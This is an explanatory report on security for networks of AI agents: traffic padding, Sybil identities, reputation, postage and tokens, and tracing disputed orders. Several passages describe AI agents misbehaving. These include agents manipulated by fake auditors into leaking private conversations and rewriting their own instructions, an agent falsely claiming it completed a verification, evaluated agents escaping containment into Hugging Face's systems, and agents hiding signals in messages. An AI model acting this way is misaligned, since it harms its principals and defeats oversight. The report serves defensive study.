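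**Cover traffic** adds dummy messages to make every task equally long, which hides the number of pieces. In a calculation on recorded traffic, Dangol turned all tasks into identical streams with fresh identifiers. This lowered the classifier's accuracy to 0.17, which is chance, but took 16 times as many bytes. In the live version with Oblivious HTTP, accuracy fell only to 0.30. Dangol attributes the difference to timing variations of less than a millisecond, which were visible because all the software ran on one computer. Accuracy fell to chance when the classifier ignored the times, but nobody has tested whether delays on a real network would hide these variations.

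With ordinary HTTPS, fresh identifiers alone reduced accuracy only to 0.92, and padding alone didn't reduce it at all. Using both reduced it to 0.32. A classifier that Dangol retrained on the protected traffic reached only 0.36.

Whether the extra time and data matter depends on the task. Six times 0.26 seconds is about 1.6 seconds, which hardly matters for a quotation that takes several minutes. If the whole exchange contains 100 kilobytes, 16 times as much is 1.6 megabytes, less than many photographs. Both would matter more to agents that exchange large files or have to react within a fraction of a second.

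Even when the streams are identical, the relay can tell that some task has begun. To hide that, the purchasing agent would have to send messages all the time. Sending one 4-kilobyte piece a second adds up to about 346 megabytes a day in each direction, for every counterparty. The supplier's software must also recognise the dummy messages after decrypting them and discard them before they reach its model. Otherwise the supplier would make thousands of unnecessary model calls to protect the manufacturer's privacy.

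A firm also can't fully protect itself if its counterparties don't take part. Dangol simulated tasks in which only some of the agents that served requests used padding and fresh identifiers. With a quarter of them protected, accuracy didn't fall at all, because a task with a few protected steps has a recognisable pattern of its own. Accuracy was still 0.91 with half protected and 0.79 with three-quarters, and it fell to 0.375 only when all of them were protected.

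### Where A2A expects a lasting identity

Dangol found that A2A relies on three assumptions that do not hold for an agent without a lasting identity. These assumptions always hold over ordinary web connections, so the specification doesn't need to state them.

A client needs a reachable address to receive updates by webhook. If the manufacturer gives every supplier the same address, anyone who sees two requests that contain it can link them. The manufacturer's purchasing agent can avoid this by asking for updates at intervals or by collecting them from a temporary queue. The only drawback is some delay, which averages 30 seconds if the agent asks once a minute.

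Login is harder to make anonymous because the methods an Agent Card usually lists, such as OAuth or a client certificate, tie each request to a known party. A fresh identifier doesn't hide an agent that still presents the same certificate. Dangol proposes replacing identity with anonymous tokens, which prove that the holder is entitled to something without showing who the holder is.

The supplier will usually still want to know who its customer is, and the manufacturer may only want to hide from the relay. The manufacturer's agent can then put its credentials inside the encrypted message and use a fresh identifier on the outside, so the supplier can still apply its list of approved buyers. But a relay that can't recognise its customers can't bill or block them in the usual way. Dangol would go further and make exchanges deniable, so that they leave no proof of who took part, but a supplier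 with an unpaid invoice would want that proof.

The third assumption, that an agent can be found at a fixed address, causes the least trouble. The supplier wants buyers to find it, so it can keep a fixed address while the buyer hides. The purchasing agent can fetch the card through Oblivious HTTP, which keeps the supplier's server from learning who is interested. Since a card lists its addresses in order of preference, the supplier could put a protected connection first and ordinary HTTPS second.

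Fetching the card this way doesn't hide a search from the registry, which has to read the query to answer it. The registry may not learn who is asking, but it learns that somebody wants bearings. If the catalogue is small enough, the purchasing agent can download all of it once a day and search it on its own machine. That would be easy today, because the survey mentioned earlier found only a few hundred valid cards on 36 million domains. The agent would also need to get the supplier's encryption key from the catalogue or the card, because requesting it separately would reveal to the registry which supplier the manufacturer had chosen.

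## How can abuse be limited when nobody can ban an account everywhere?

Suppose the supplier lets each unknown identity send its sales agent up to 20 messages a day. Someone with 1,000 identities can send 20,000 messages a day without breaking the rule. If the supplier blocks all 1,000, the sender can replace them in seconds by generating new key pairs. Security researchers call these Sybil identities, meaning identities that look independent but have one controller.

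The supplier could set a single limit for all strangers, such as 200 messages a day. This would protect its budget, but it could also block new customers. If 100 genuine buyers each send one request on the day the 20,000 messages arrive, and software picks 200 messages at random, about one genuine request gets through.

Without a central operator to close all of a spammer's accounts at once, the supplier has to make extra identities useless or expensive.

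### Why an outsider can't count the parties

In *The Sybil Attack*, John Douceur (2002) asked whether participants who know one another only through messages can tell how many separate parties they are dealing with. His model has no authority that vouches for one identity per party, but it otherwise favors the defenders, since every message arrives on time and nobody can break the cryptography. In this model, two identities can prove they belong to different parties only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

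Douceur proves four limits on such tests:

1. If an attacker has 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest participant the supplier wants to admit, it can pass the test for 1,000 identities.
2. If the supplier tests identities one after another, the attacker can reuse the same computer each time and create any number of them.
3. If the supplier accepts anyone for whom five accepted identities vouch, an attacker who gets five identities accepted can vouch for any number of others.
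4. If 10,000 honest participants run their tests at different times and five vouchers are enough, even the weakest attacker can obtain 10,000 / 5 = 2,000 identities by presenting a different one to each group of five.

To keep Sybil identities out, all participants would need nearly equal resources and would have to test every identity at the same moment. They would also have to reject any identity unless the number of others vouching for it exceeded the number of dishonest parties in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network, and they don't fit a market in which one agent runs on a small firm's server and another in a data centre.

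The proof concerns only whether identities are distinct, so it doesn't rule out other ways to limit abuse. Douceur also points out that many systems without an official authority rely on a hidden one, such as the bodies that allocate network addresses and domain names. For example, a supplier that accepts one buyer per domain relies on the domain-name system. This rule makes identities harder to get, but a domain may cost only $10 a year, so an abuser could still buy many.

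Issuing certificates through an explicit authority is slow and expensive. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, someone has to check by hand or in person that each party gets only one certificate, and detect lost or stolen certificates.

### What honest newcomers pay

If cheats can easily change their names, a buyer with no record may be a cheat with a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, model this problem as a game where many players repeatedly meet at random, can change their names, and sometimes cheat by mistake. Most players can still cooperate if newcomers accept poor treatment from players with a good reputation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable pattern of behaviour produces significantly more cooperation.

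Suppose the supplier makes new buyers pay in advance for their first ten orders, and this costs each buyer $50 per order in lost credit and extra work, or $500 in total. A cheat who bears this cost, leaves a $400 invoice unpaid and returns under a new name loses $100 each time. An honest buyer bears the same cost, which comes to $5 an order if it places 100 orders. But if a cheat could gain $5,000, the cost would have to rise more than tenfold to deter cheating, and many honest small firms couldn't afford it.

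The dues could be lower if names were harder to replace. Ford and Strauss argued that online misbehaviour results from disposable identities rather than from anonymity. They proposed "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each receives one pseudonym. The equivalent for agents is one credential per principal, with a single allowance shared by all of that principal's agents. Reid and colleagues recommend linking every agent to a verified human principal, but add that checks based on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards are hard to scale.

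### Three auditors and an accusation

Sybil identities can also make a false claim look well supported. Microsoft Research tested this on the internal platform where it ran its relay game. The attacker, called Alice, registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each wrote to a victim's agent about the same invented audit, in different words, and named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it, so an agent that checked with them was asking Alice each time.

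Many agents complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had exchanged private messages with, a summary of each conversation, and the times and number of messages. Another ran a function that added Alice's text to its standing instructions. Some agents refused, and one remarked that agreement among several senders is not a credential.

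In the other experiment, Alice got an agent named Bob to post a false claim that a third agent, Charlie, was behaving suspiciously. She then nudged a few others to upvote and comment on the post. It drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from Bob. Some agents invented supporting details, claiming, for example, that Charlie had been "probing for access permissions". An agent that called the thread a witch hunt got more downvotes than upvotes. Downvotes matter on this platform because agents with low scores lose access to some tools.

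A rule of one identity per party would have stopped the false auditors, but not the accusation, because the 42 agents that commented were genuine. Their comments weren't independent evidence, since they were all based on one invented claim. Reid and colleagues cite a related experiment in which one persuasive agent reduced the accuracy of a group debate by 10 to 40 percentage points.

Microsoft Research gives no success rate for these attacks either. In both cases, the agent's software should count a confirmation only if it comes from a source the agent's owner chose. If the victim's software had looked up the audit department in its owner's directory, the two extra auditors would not have helped Alice. The software could also require a signed message from Charlie containing the suspicious request before acting on an accusation.

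### Moltbook's 88 agents per owner

When registration is free, one owner can register many agents, as happened on Moltbook, a social network for agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that Wiz found a database key in the site's public code in early 2026. The site advertised 1.5 million agents, but the database listed only 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Anyone could register millions more with a simple program. Owning several agents isn't abuse, and a few owners may account for most of the total. But if each agent had one vote or one message allowance, the average owner would have 88 votes or allowances.

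Moltbook also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script, according to Wiz's Gal Nagli, quoted in Fortune (2026). The spam figures therefore describe accounts and aren't good evidence of how AI agents behave by themselves.

Estimates of spam vary a lot. *Form Without Function* (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days, and found spam flags on 10 per cent of the posts and 1.1 per cent of the comments. These figures depend on how well the flags caught spam. In a different sample, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) looked for posts that a few accounts had flooded with repetitive comments. Only 0.8 per cent of posts fit, but they held about half of all stored comments, including any honest comments under those posts.

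Some of the flooding came from only a few accounts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) attributes 7,179 posts on 31 January to two apparent spam campaigns involving two accounts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about 426 a day. A limit of 20 posts a day per account would have cut the campaigns to 40 posts and the busy account to 300. Such a limit is therefore worth having, although determined senders would respond by registering more accounts.

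Some owners may already be running several agents. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for agents that posted identical texts, were active at the same times, had numbered versions of the same name or replied to themselves. Of 27,270 agents, 13.7 per cent showed at least one of these signs. The signs don't prove a common owner, since two strangers can copy the same text. A careful owner would also avoid all four, so the check can miss agents that do share an owner.

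### Blocking alone and together

**Local blocking** is the only control that requires no one else's agreement. The supplier's software refuses a key, a domain or everything from a particular relay. This takes little effort, but a swindler who visits 10,000 suppliers can deceive each of them once. Blocking a whole relay also stops new identities on that relay, but it shuts out the relay's honest customers.

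Suppliers can report abusive senders to a **shared blocklist**, which other suppliers' software downloads every hour. This works best when the sender's identifier is hard to replace. If a domain costs $10 and is listed after 500 messages, the abuser pays 2 cents per message. A free key is listed just as quickly, but by then the abuser has switched to another one.

A false report can do as much damage as a true one, as Charlie's case suggests. A competitor who gets the manufacturer's domain onto a widely used list could cut the manufacturer off from most suppliers in an hour. The list's operator can ask for the signed message as evidence, but the signature doesn't prove the message was unwelcome, and the supplier may reveal details of its own business by submitting it. Subscribers can also wait to block a domain until it appears on two lists that don't copy from each other.

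### Scores that start from known contacts

The supplier doesn't need to count identities if it limits how many introductions it accepts through each firm it already knows. Suppose it lets the steel mill introduce ten strangers a month, and lets those strangers use part of the same allowance to introduce others. A swindler who deceives the mill can create 1,000 identities that vouch for one another, but together they get at most ten introductions a month, because they all share the mill's allowance. Douceur's third limit doesn't apply, because having more identities vouch for a stranger doesn't increase that allowance.

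Researchers have developed more elaborate versions, such as SybilGuard and SybilLimit. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) explains that these systems depend on fake identities having few trust links to honest ones, so the links have to be hard to obtain. If the swindler deceives 15 of the supplier's 20 contacts, it gets 150 introductions. Agents that accept anyone who writes politely would be easy to deceive, so the supplier should count only relationships that took real effort, such as a year of paid invoices.

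A score of this kind is personal, so the manufacturer may rank high with one supplier and be unknown to another. This makes it harder to manipulate a firm's score with everyone at once, but the score is less useful to newcomers. The software also has to know who deals with whom, which many firms treat as confidential.

### Public reputation for sale

A public record of ratings would help a newcomer more, because a good review from one customer would count with all the others. The most ambitious attempt so far is ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries on Ethereum and other blockchains. Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents* credits the standard to employees of the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google. The standard has one registry for identities, one for customers' ratings and one for independent checks of an agent's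 work.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May. The registry for independent checks wasn't running yet, so buyers could rely only on the ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
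| Median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Reviewers who appear to be Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose reputation those reviewers affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating once those reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The software doesn't let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using a second account. The ratings also use different scales, and a single extreme value can change an agent's overall score. Xiong and colleagues identify Sybil reviewers by coordinated behaviour, so they may have flagged some genuine customers who came through the same platform. On Ethereum, the flagged reviewers affected only about a quarter of rated agents. A buyer who could filter out their ratings would still have some information there, but almost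 none on Base.

Few of the ratings refer to a verifiable transaction. The format has an optional field for proof of payment, and requiring it would make fake reviews more expensive. But a swindler could buy from their own agent, get the money back and lose only the transaction fee. Buyers should therefore give more weight to reviewers they can identify independently.

Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification, instead gives each agent a score from 0 to 1,000 in a registry. The score combines five measures, including security and the quality of the agent's work. A recipient uses the registry's score and ignores any score the agent claims for itself. New agents start at 500, and the default threshold for trusting an agent is 700, so new agents must raise their scores before they are trusted by default. But an agent that has fallen to 250 can register again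 and start at 500, unless registration itself is difficult or expensive.

The draft also lets agents endorse one another, but it doesn't yet require signatures on the endorsements, and Microsoft advises recipients to treat them only as information. By default, the draft limits each identifier to 10 requests a second and all agents together to 100, so ten identities can use up the whole allowance and make everyone else wait.

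Whoever runs the registry can raise or lower any agent's score. Even if the operator is honest, language models that summarise feedback can give praise too much weight, according to Reid and colleagues. They conclude that no reputation system now in use both resists Sybil identities and corrects this bias.

### Putting a price on identities

If identities cost money, 1,000 of them cost 1,000 times as much, provided that each one really needs its own payment. Maleki and colleagues show how this assumption fails when several identities can share the resource that a system charges for. If one phone number costs K and can verify m accounts, and each account costs a further c to set up, the cost per account is

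K/m + c, instead of K + c

Suppose a phone number costs $1 and can verify ten accounts, and setting up each account costs another 5 cents. An honest newcomer pays $1.05 for one account, while an attacker who uses each number for ten accounts pays 15 cents per account. Doubling the price of a number would add $1 to the newcomer's cost but only 10 cents to the attacker's cost per account. Limiting each number to one account would instead raise the attacker's cost to $1.05 per account without changing the newcomer's.

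Maleki and colleagues use published prices for phone verification to calculate that per-account estimates overstate an attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also study the anonymity network Tor, which in 2023 raised the number of relays it allows at one network address from two to eight. In their model, the change made one attack on Tor 8 to 72 per cent cheaper, depending on the price of an address relative to a relay.

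A **deposit** is easier on honest newcomers because they get it back. The manufacturer might deposit $10 with an escrow company and lose it if a recipient proves abuse. At 5 per cent interest, the manufacturer gives up 50 cents a year. A spammer who sends 20 messages a day and loses the deposit after one day pays 50 cents a message. If the spammer keeps the deposit for 25 days before losing it, the cost falls to 2 cents a message, so deposits work only if victims complain promptly and someone decides their cases quickly.

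That person has considerable power too. If the recipient keeps the forfeited deposit, it gains from false complaints. If the money goes to charity, a competitor can still use a false complaint to hurt the manufacturer. Deposits can also add up. A buyer that has to leave $10 with each of 1,000 suppliers has $10,000 it can't use for anything else.

### Putting a price on messages

Postage charges for each message, so it makes no difference how many identities the sender has. It deters a profit-seeking sender if the price is higher than what an average message earns:

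price > chance of success × gain from a success

If one advertising message in 1,000 earns $20, each is worth 2 cents on average. At 5 cents a message, the 20,000 daily messages would cost $1,000 and earn $400. But if a swindler has a 1 per cent chance of getting the manufacturer to pay a false $5,000 invoice, that message is worth $50, and a 5-cent stamp makes no difference. The table adds an honest request that has one chance in ten of saving the buyer $100:

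| Message | Chance of success | Gain | Average value | Worth sending at $1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk advertisement | 0.1% | $20 | 2 cents | No |
| Honest request for a quotation | 10% | $100 | $10 | Yes |
| Targeted fraud | 1% | $5,000 | $50 | Yes |

Any price high enough to deter the fraud would deter the honest buyer first. So although postage can reduce bulk abuse, the manufacturer still needs a rule that payments go only to the bank account on file. Bulk senders may also get better at choosing their targets. If a language model writes a different message for each recipient and the success rate rises to one in 100, the break-even price rises from 2 cents to 20 cents.

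For agents, postage could also cover the recipient's costs. If the sales agent needs ten cents' worth of model calls to answer a request, a ten-cent stamp pays for them. But a recipient that keeps the money could publish an attractive Agent Card, collect thousands of stamps and never reply. Sending the fees to a third party would remove that incentive, but the recipient would then have to pay for its own model calls.

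Critics object that abusers may pay with other people's money. An intruder who takes over a purchasing agent with $100 of prepaid postage can send 5,000 messages at 2 cents each. A daily cap limits how much each owner can lose, but it doesn't limit the abuse from thousands of hijacked agents.

Fees also exclude poor senders. A manufacturer would hardly notice paying $1 for 50 requests at 2 cents each, but a one-person workshop that earns $5 a day would spend a fifth of a day's income on them. Suppliers could exempt approved contacts and refund strangers whose messages they welcome. If they refunded nine messages out of ten, the workshop would pay 10 cents. But the workshop would still need the dollar in advance, and a convincing swindler would get refunds too.

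**Proof of work** replaces money with computing time, so nobody has to handle payments. The sender searches for a number that, combined with the message, produces a hash ending in a given number of zeros. Finding it takes many attempts, but the recipient can check it by computing a single hash. When under attack, the recipient can make the search harder by requiring more zeros.

It is hard to choose how difficult the puzzle should be. If a processor core rents for 4 cents an hour, a puzzle that costs 2 cents takes half an hour, which is a long delay for an agent that only needs to ask the price of bearings. Someone with 10,000 hijacked computers, each solving 48 puzzles a day, could still send 480,000 messages a day and pay nothing. Laurie and Clayton made this objection for email in 2004. As Maleki and colleagues summarise it, a puzzle hard enough to deter spammers with many hijacked machines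 would also burden legitimate senders. Newer designs raise the difficulty only during an attack and make the attacker do more work than honest users, but when the attacker uses hijacked computers, their owners still pay for that work.

### Allowances without names

A supplier may want to limit a stranger's messages without knowing who the stranger is, and the manufacturer may not want each request for a price to be traceable to it. Anonymous rate-limited tokens can satisfy both:

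1. The manufacturer proves to an issuer that it is a registered company. The issuer allows each company 20 first contacts a day.
2. The purchasing agent generates 20 random numbers and disguises them mathematically.
3. The issuer signs the disguised numbers without being able to read them.
4. The purchasing agent removes the disguise, and the signatures remain valid for the original numbers.
5. The agent attaches one number to its first message. The supplier checks the issuer's signature and makes sure that nobody has used the number before.

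The issuer knows that it gave the manufacturer 20 tokens but can't recognise them later. The supplier learns only that some registered company sent the request. David Chaum invented this kind of "blind" signature in the early 1980s, and the IETF published a related standard, Privacy Pass, in 2024.

The limit applies to each company, so extra keys don't help the sender. A swindler who wants to send more messages has to register more companies. If each company costs $50 and lasts 30 days before the issuer closes its account, 1,000 companies can send 600,000 messages for $50,000, or about 8 cents each. That is too expensive for bulk advertising but very cheap for targeted fraud. Companies may also sell their unused tokens.

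To stop a sender from showing the same token to every supplier, the suppliers can share a record of used numbers, or the agent can tie each token to one recipient when creating it. Because the tokens are anonymous, neither a supplier that receives a fraudulent message nor the issuer can find out which company got the token. The supplier can only stop accepting that issuer's tokens, which also punishes every honest company that uses them. Issuers therefore have reason to be strict about whom they admit, and a few strict issuers could decide who may write to strangers.

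### What happened to email

Email's original design let senders write any address in the "from" line, so blocking an address was useless. Three later standards addressed this. SPF lets a domain's owner publish which servers may send its mail, DKIM adds a signature, and DMARC lets the owner specify what recipients should do with messages that fail the checks. Spammers can authenticate their own domains, but recipients can then block those domains. Together with content filters and shared blocklists of network addresses, these standards made most people's inboxes usable, although spammers still send an enormous amount of mail.

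The same measures gave large mailbox providers a great deal of power. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use all three standards, make unsubscribing easy and keep spam complaints below 0.3 per cent. Recipients probably benefit from these rules, but two companies set them for anyone who wants to reach their users. People who run small mail servers also complain that their messages go to spam even when they follow every rule. A new server has to put up with worse treatment while it builds a good record with each big provider, much like the newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's game.

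There is good reason to expect the same with agents. A provider that handles mail for a billion people may receive thousands of messages from a new sender in the first hour, while a small server receives one. The large provider can judge the sender sooner, so its filter works better and it attracts more users. Companies that host many agents would have the same advantage. ERC-8004 was designed to work without such a gatekeeper, and most of its reviewers appear to be fake. Reid and colleagues write that no body has the standing and funding to issue identities for all agents.

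Supporters of open networks can reply that agents start with better tools than email had. Email added signatures decades after its launch, while agents can sign messages from the start and ask for consent before the first one. An agent can also present a token or pay 2 cents without involving a person. If suppliers accept tokens from several competing issuers and combine them with introductions from their own contacts, no single company has to decide who may write to whom.

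A free issuer can also become widely used without judging its users. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that gives websites free certificates automatically and helped make encrypted connections almost universal. But it checks only that an applicant controls a domain, so a swindler with 1,000 domains can get 1,000 certificates. To limit abuse, someone also has to decide which domains deserve a stranger's attention, and making that judgement gave the large mail providers their power.

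The optimists' case is therefore stronger for firms that already have contacts, since they can rely on their own records and introductions. Large filters will probably have an advantage with first messages from strangers, as they do in email. Suppliers would depend less on these filters if they could switch without losing their lists of approved and blocked senders, and if a buyer rejected by one filter could still reach suppliers that use another.

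## How can a harmful exchange be traced and repaired across owners?

In Microsoft's "onboarding buddy" test, the attacker, Alice, obtained health information about the principal of an agent named Bob without ever writing to Bob. Another agent, Charlie, questioned Bob in its own words and passed the answers to Alice. Microsoft Research found no trace of Alice after the first hop.

Suppose Bob's principal discovers the leak and reads Bob's log, which contains only friendly messages from Charlie. Alice's instruction is in Charlie's log, but Charlie's principal doesn't know anything has happened. In other tests, agents passed invented security alerts on to their principals, so the attack reached people Alice had never contacted. The researchers knew the whole route because they had started the attack. Anyone else would have to follow messages across the entire network to trace it, and nobody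 can do that when the agents have different owners.

A victim may not know which owner to ask. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) states that OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

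In a longer chain, investigators have to trace the exchange from one owner to the next. If each owner has usable records and shares them 80 per cent of the time, investigators can trace it through three owners about 51 per cent of the time and through five about 33 per cent. Reid and colleagues describe difficulties that would remain even with complete records. Agents may hide signals in ordinary-looking messages or drift into wording that people can't follow, and events may happen faster than people can review them.

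### A trail for one disputed order

Suppose the supplier delivers 4,000 bearings and bills $8,000, but the manufacturer says it wanted 400. The relay may have changed the number, the purchasing agent's model may have got it wrong, or one of the firms may be lying. The two firms can narrow down the cause if their software kept the right records.

The most useful record is the order itself, with the purchasing agent's signature covering the quantity, price, recipient and time. If the signature covers "4,000", the relay didn't change the number. The supplier should also sign a receipt for each message it gets. If the manufacturer sent a correction an hour later, it can use the receipt to prove that the correction arrived. A dishonest supplier can refuse to sign a receipt, so the purchasing agent should treat a correction without one as undelivered and alert a person.

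Each message should also contain a hash of the message it answers. The order is then tied to the exact quotation the purchasing agent accepted, and the supplier can't later substitute one with a minimum quantity of 4,000. The purchasing agent can also add a hash of the internal task that led to the order. It combines the task with a random number before hashing so that the supplier can't find the text by hashing likely guesses. In a dispute, the manufacturer can reveal the task and show that the quantity in it was 400.

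In Charlie's case, such a link would have let Bob's principal see that an earlier message led to the questionnaire, and Charlie's principal could have looked up that message.

The supplier also needs a record of the agent's authority. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank would include the principal, whoever made the grant, the agent, the permitted acts and their limits, whether the agent may act alone or delegate further, and whether the grant is still valid. The supplier should also store the result of its validity check, because the manufacturer may later change the grant.

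Finally, both firms can enter hashes of these records in a log with outside witnesses, like the public logs of keys. The table shows what each record proves, and to whom:

| Record | To the other owner | To an arbitrator | To a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed order | The holder of the agent's key approved 4,000 bearings for $8,000 | The same, if the firms agreed beforehand whose key it is | The same, once other evidence links the key to the manufacturer |
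| Signed receipt | The supplier got the order or the correction | The supplier can't deny getting it, but the time comes from its own clock | The same; the court may also obtain the relay's delivery records |
| Linked hashes | Which quotation the order accepted | The order of the messages, and whether one is missing | The same, probably with an expert to explain the method |
| Grant and validity check | The agent could spend up to $10,000 that day | Whether the order was within the grant | Evidence of authority, which the court weighs against the firms' conduct |
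| Witnessed log | Nobody has changed the entries since the witnesses signed | The same, if the witnesses are independent of both firms | Evidence that the records existed by a certain date |

An arbitrator's power comes from a contract, so the firms can agree in advance which keys are theirs and which records count as evidence. Firms that haven't dealt with each other before rarely have such a contract, but their agents can include the terms in the first order. A court doesn't need the firms' agreement and can usually compel outsiders, such as the relay company, to produce records. But a lawsuit may cost more than the $8,000 order of bearings, especially if the firms are in different countries.

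Companies have begun to sell parts of this trail. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a gateway that commits hashes of its logs to a witnessed log, while the contents stay in the customer's storage. According to Traefik, witnesses can expose a rewritten or shortened history even if the operator controls both the log and its signing key. The gateway also records the actions it refused, whereas the receipts described in Biometric Update's *Nuggets, Innovation Labs advance governance for autonomous AI agents* cover the actions that the software allowed. Refusals can be important evidence. If the gateway had refused a $50,000 order from the purchasing agent two minutes before the disputed one, that would suggest something had already gone wrong.

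A witnessed log has limits. If the witnesses sign once an hour, the operator can still rewrite entries made since the last signature. Witnessing also doesn't correct an entry that was false when the operator made it. The manufacturer can refuse to hand over a record whose hash is in the log, and the arbitrator then knows that the record exists but not what it contains.

### Why the model ordered 4,000

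Suppose the signature is genuine and the mistake happened inside the purchasing agent. A good log contains the model's full input, its output and its version. The log may show that the quotation included a sentence urging buyers to order in thousands, but it can't show that this sentence caused the order.

The agent's own explanation is poor evidence. On Microsoft's platform, one agent reported that it had already completed a verification, but the system logs contained no sign of it. The manufacturer can learn more by running the same input through the model 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. If the model orders 4,000 bearings in 60 runs with the sentence and in 2 without it, the sentence makes the mistake more likely. The test measures only the model's tendency, so it can't establish what caused the original order, and it is impossible if the provider has withdrawn that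 version of the model.

A clean log can also mislead investigators. In May 2026, six cyber agencies from five countries published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, the guidance describes a "confused deputy", an agent with too many permissions that is tricked into misusing them. Because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the system produces "audit logs that appear legitimate and delay detection".

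### Signed evidence or deniable messages

Anyone who obtains a signed message can check the signature, including people the signer never wanted to convince. If the purchasing agent signs a message that states its target price, the supplier can show a rival both the price and proof that it came from the agent. The same problem arose with email in 2016, when hackers stole messages from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign and outsiders used DKIM signatures to confirm that many of the leaked messages were genuine.

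Two agents can avoid this with deniable authentication. They share a secret key, which the sender uses to compute a short code for each message. The purchasing agent didn't write the message itself, so it can conclude that the code came from the supplier's agent. An outsider can't draw that conclusion, because the manufacturer could have computed the same code. Off-the-Record Messaging brought this idea to chat programs in 2004.

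Deniability is most valuable for people whose agents discuss health, money or a job search, because a thief who steals the log gets the text but no proof of who wrote it. It also protects a swindler, since the victim can't prove to an arbitrator what the swindler's agent promised. Both effects are weaker in practice than in theory, because courts accept unsigned emails and testimony.

For the bearings order, it is sensible to keep the bargaining deniable but sign the final quotation and order. A false claim made during bargaining, such as that the bearings tolerate a certain speed, would then be hard to prove, so the purchasing agent should insist that the signed order include any claim it relies on.

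The firms could also sign everything with a temporary key and publish the private half after 90 days, when the dispute period ends. Anyone could then forge their signatures, so the firms could plausibly deny having signed a message. This fails if a witnessed log contains a hash of the signed message, because the hash proves that the signature existed while the key was still secret. Firms that want their bargaining to become deniable have to keep it out of the log.

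### Reporting one message without opening the rest

Message franking is a compromise that Facebook introduced in 2016 for encrypted chats in Messenger. It lets a recipient prove to a moderator that a particular account sent an abusive message. If the relay company acted as moderator for agents, it would work like this:

1. The sender's software picks a random key and uses it to compute a commitment, or hidden fingerprint, of the message.
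2. It encrypts the message and the random key together, and sends the commitment outside the encryption.
3. The relay adds a stamp that covers the commitment, the sender, the recipient and the time. It computes the stamp with a secret key of its own.
4. The supplier's software decrypts the message and checks the commitment. If the two don't match, it discards the message, because the supplier couldn't report it later.
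5. To report abuse, the supplier sends the relay company the message, the random key, the commitment and the stamp.

The company checks its own stamp and recomputes the commitment. It can then read the reported message, but every other message stays encrypted. Nobody else can check the stamp, so the sender can still publicly deny the message. The company could invent a message and stamp it, so the method works only if both sides trust the company. If a stranger's text influenced the sender's agent, the stamp identifies the agent's account, not the stranger.

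On a direct connection with no moderator, the firms have to replace the stamp, the judge and the penalty. Asymmetric message franking, which Tyagi and colleagues described in 2019, removes the need for a stamp by having the sender attach a proof that only the recipient and a named judge can check. Both firms would have to accept the same judge before the first message, and the supplier's software would have to reject messages that name a different one. The judge can't expel anyone, so a ruling matters only if other firms act on it, for example by blocking the sender or taking its deposit.

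### Stopping the damage

Suppose the manufacturer discovers on Tuesday that a hostile instruction in a quotation entered the purchasing agent's memory the previous Friday. The agent has since ordered from three suppliers. The manufacturer should first use ordinary software to stop the agent's outgoing messages and payments. It should then copy the agent's memory and logs before anyone cleans them, since the copies may be the only evidence of what happened.

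Many firms may be unable to contain a misbehaving agent quickly. Zuplo cites an analysis by Kiteworks, a security vendor, in which 60 per cent of organisations couldn't quickly terminate such an agent and 55 per cent couldn't isolate their AI systems from the wider network.

Next, the manufacturer revokes the agent's key and grants, including any grants it passed to sub-agents, and warns the agent's contacts. It should sign the warning with a different key, because an attacker may control the agent's key. The warning should have fixed fields for the revoked key, the affected period and the message identifiers, so that a supplier's software can suspend the agent without a model reading free text. Software can safely act on a firm's warning that it has revoked its own key, but a warning about another firm should only prompt a person to investigate, since it may be false.

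The manufacturer can clean its agent's memory by restoring a copy from Thursday, though this also deletes three working days of legitimate notes. If the software labelled each entry with its source, the manufacturer could instead delete only the entries that came from the hostile quotation. But the model may have mixed the instruction into later notes, so anything it wrote after reading the quotation is suspect. The three suppliers have to check their own agents before the manufacturer's agent reconnects, or a self-spreading message could come back.

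Payments are easier to stop than to reverse. A card company can often reverse a disputed payment for months afterward. A bank transfer may be lost once the recipient has moved the money, and a blockchain payment generally can't be undone without the recipient's help. The manufacturer can therefore arrange a clearance period, during which an escrow company holds the money and either owner can object.

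Suppose one $8,000 order in 1,000 is harmful, and the manufacturer would notice three-quarters of these within two days. A two-day hold saves an average of 0.001 × 0.75 × $8,000 = $6 per order, while two days' interest at 5 per cent a year costs about $2.20. The supplier can ship at once because it knows the money is there, but then it risks having to take the bearings back. That risk may be acceptable for standard parts, but for custom parts the clearance period should end before the supplier starts to make them.

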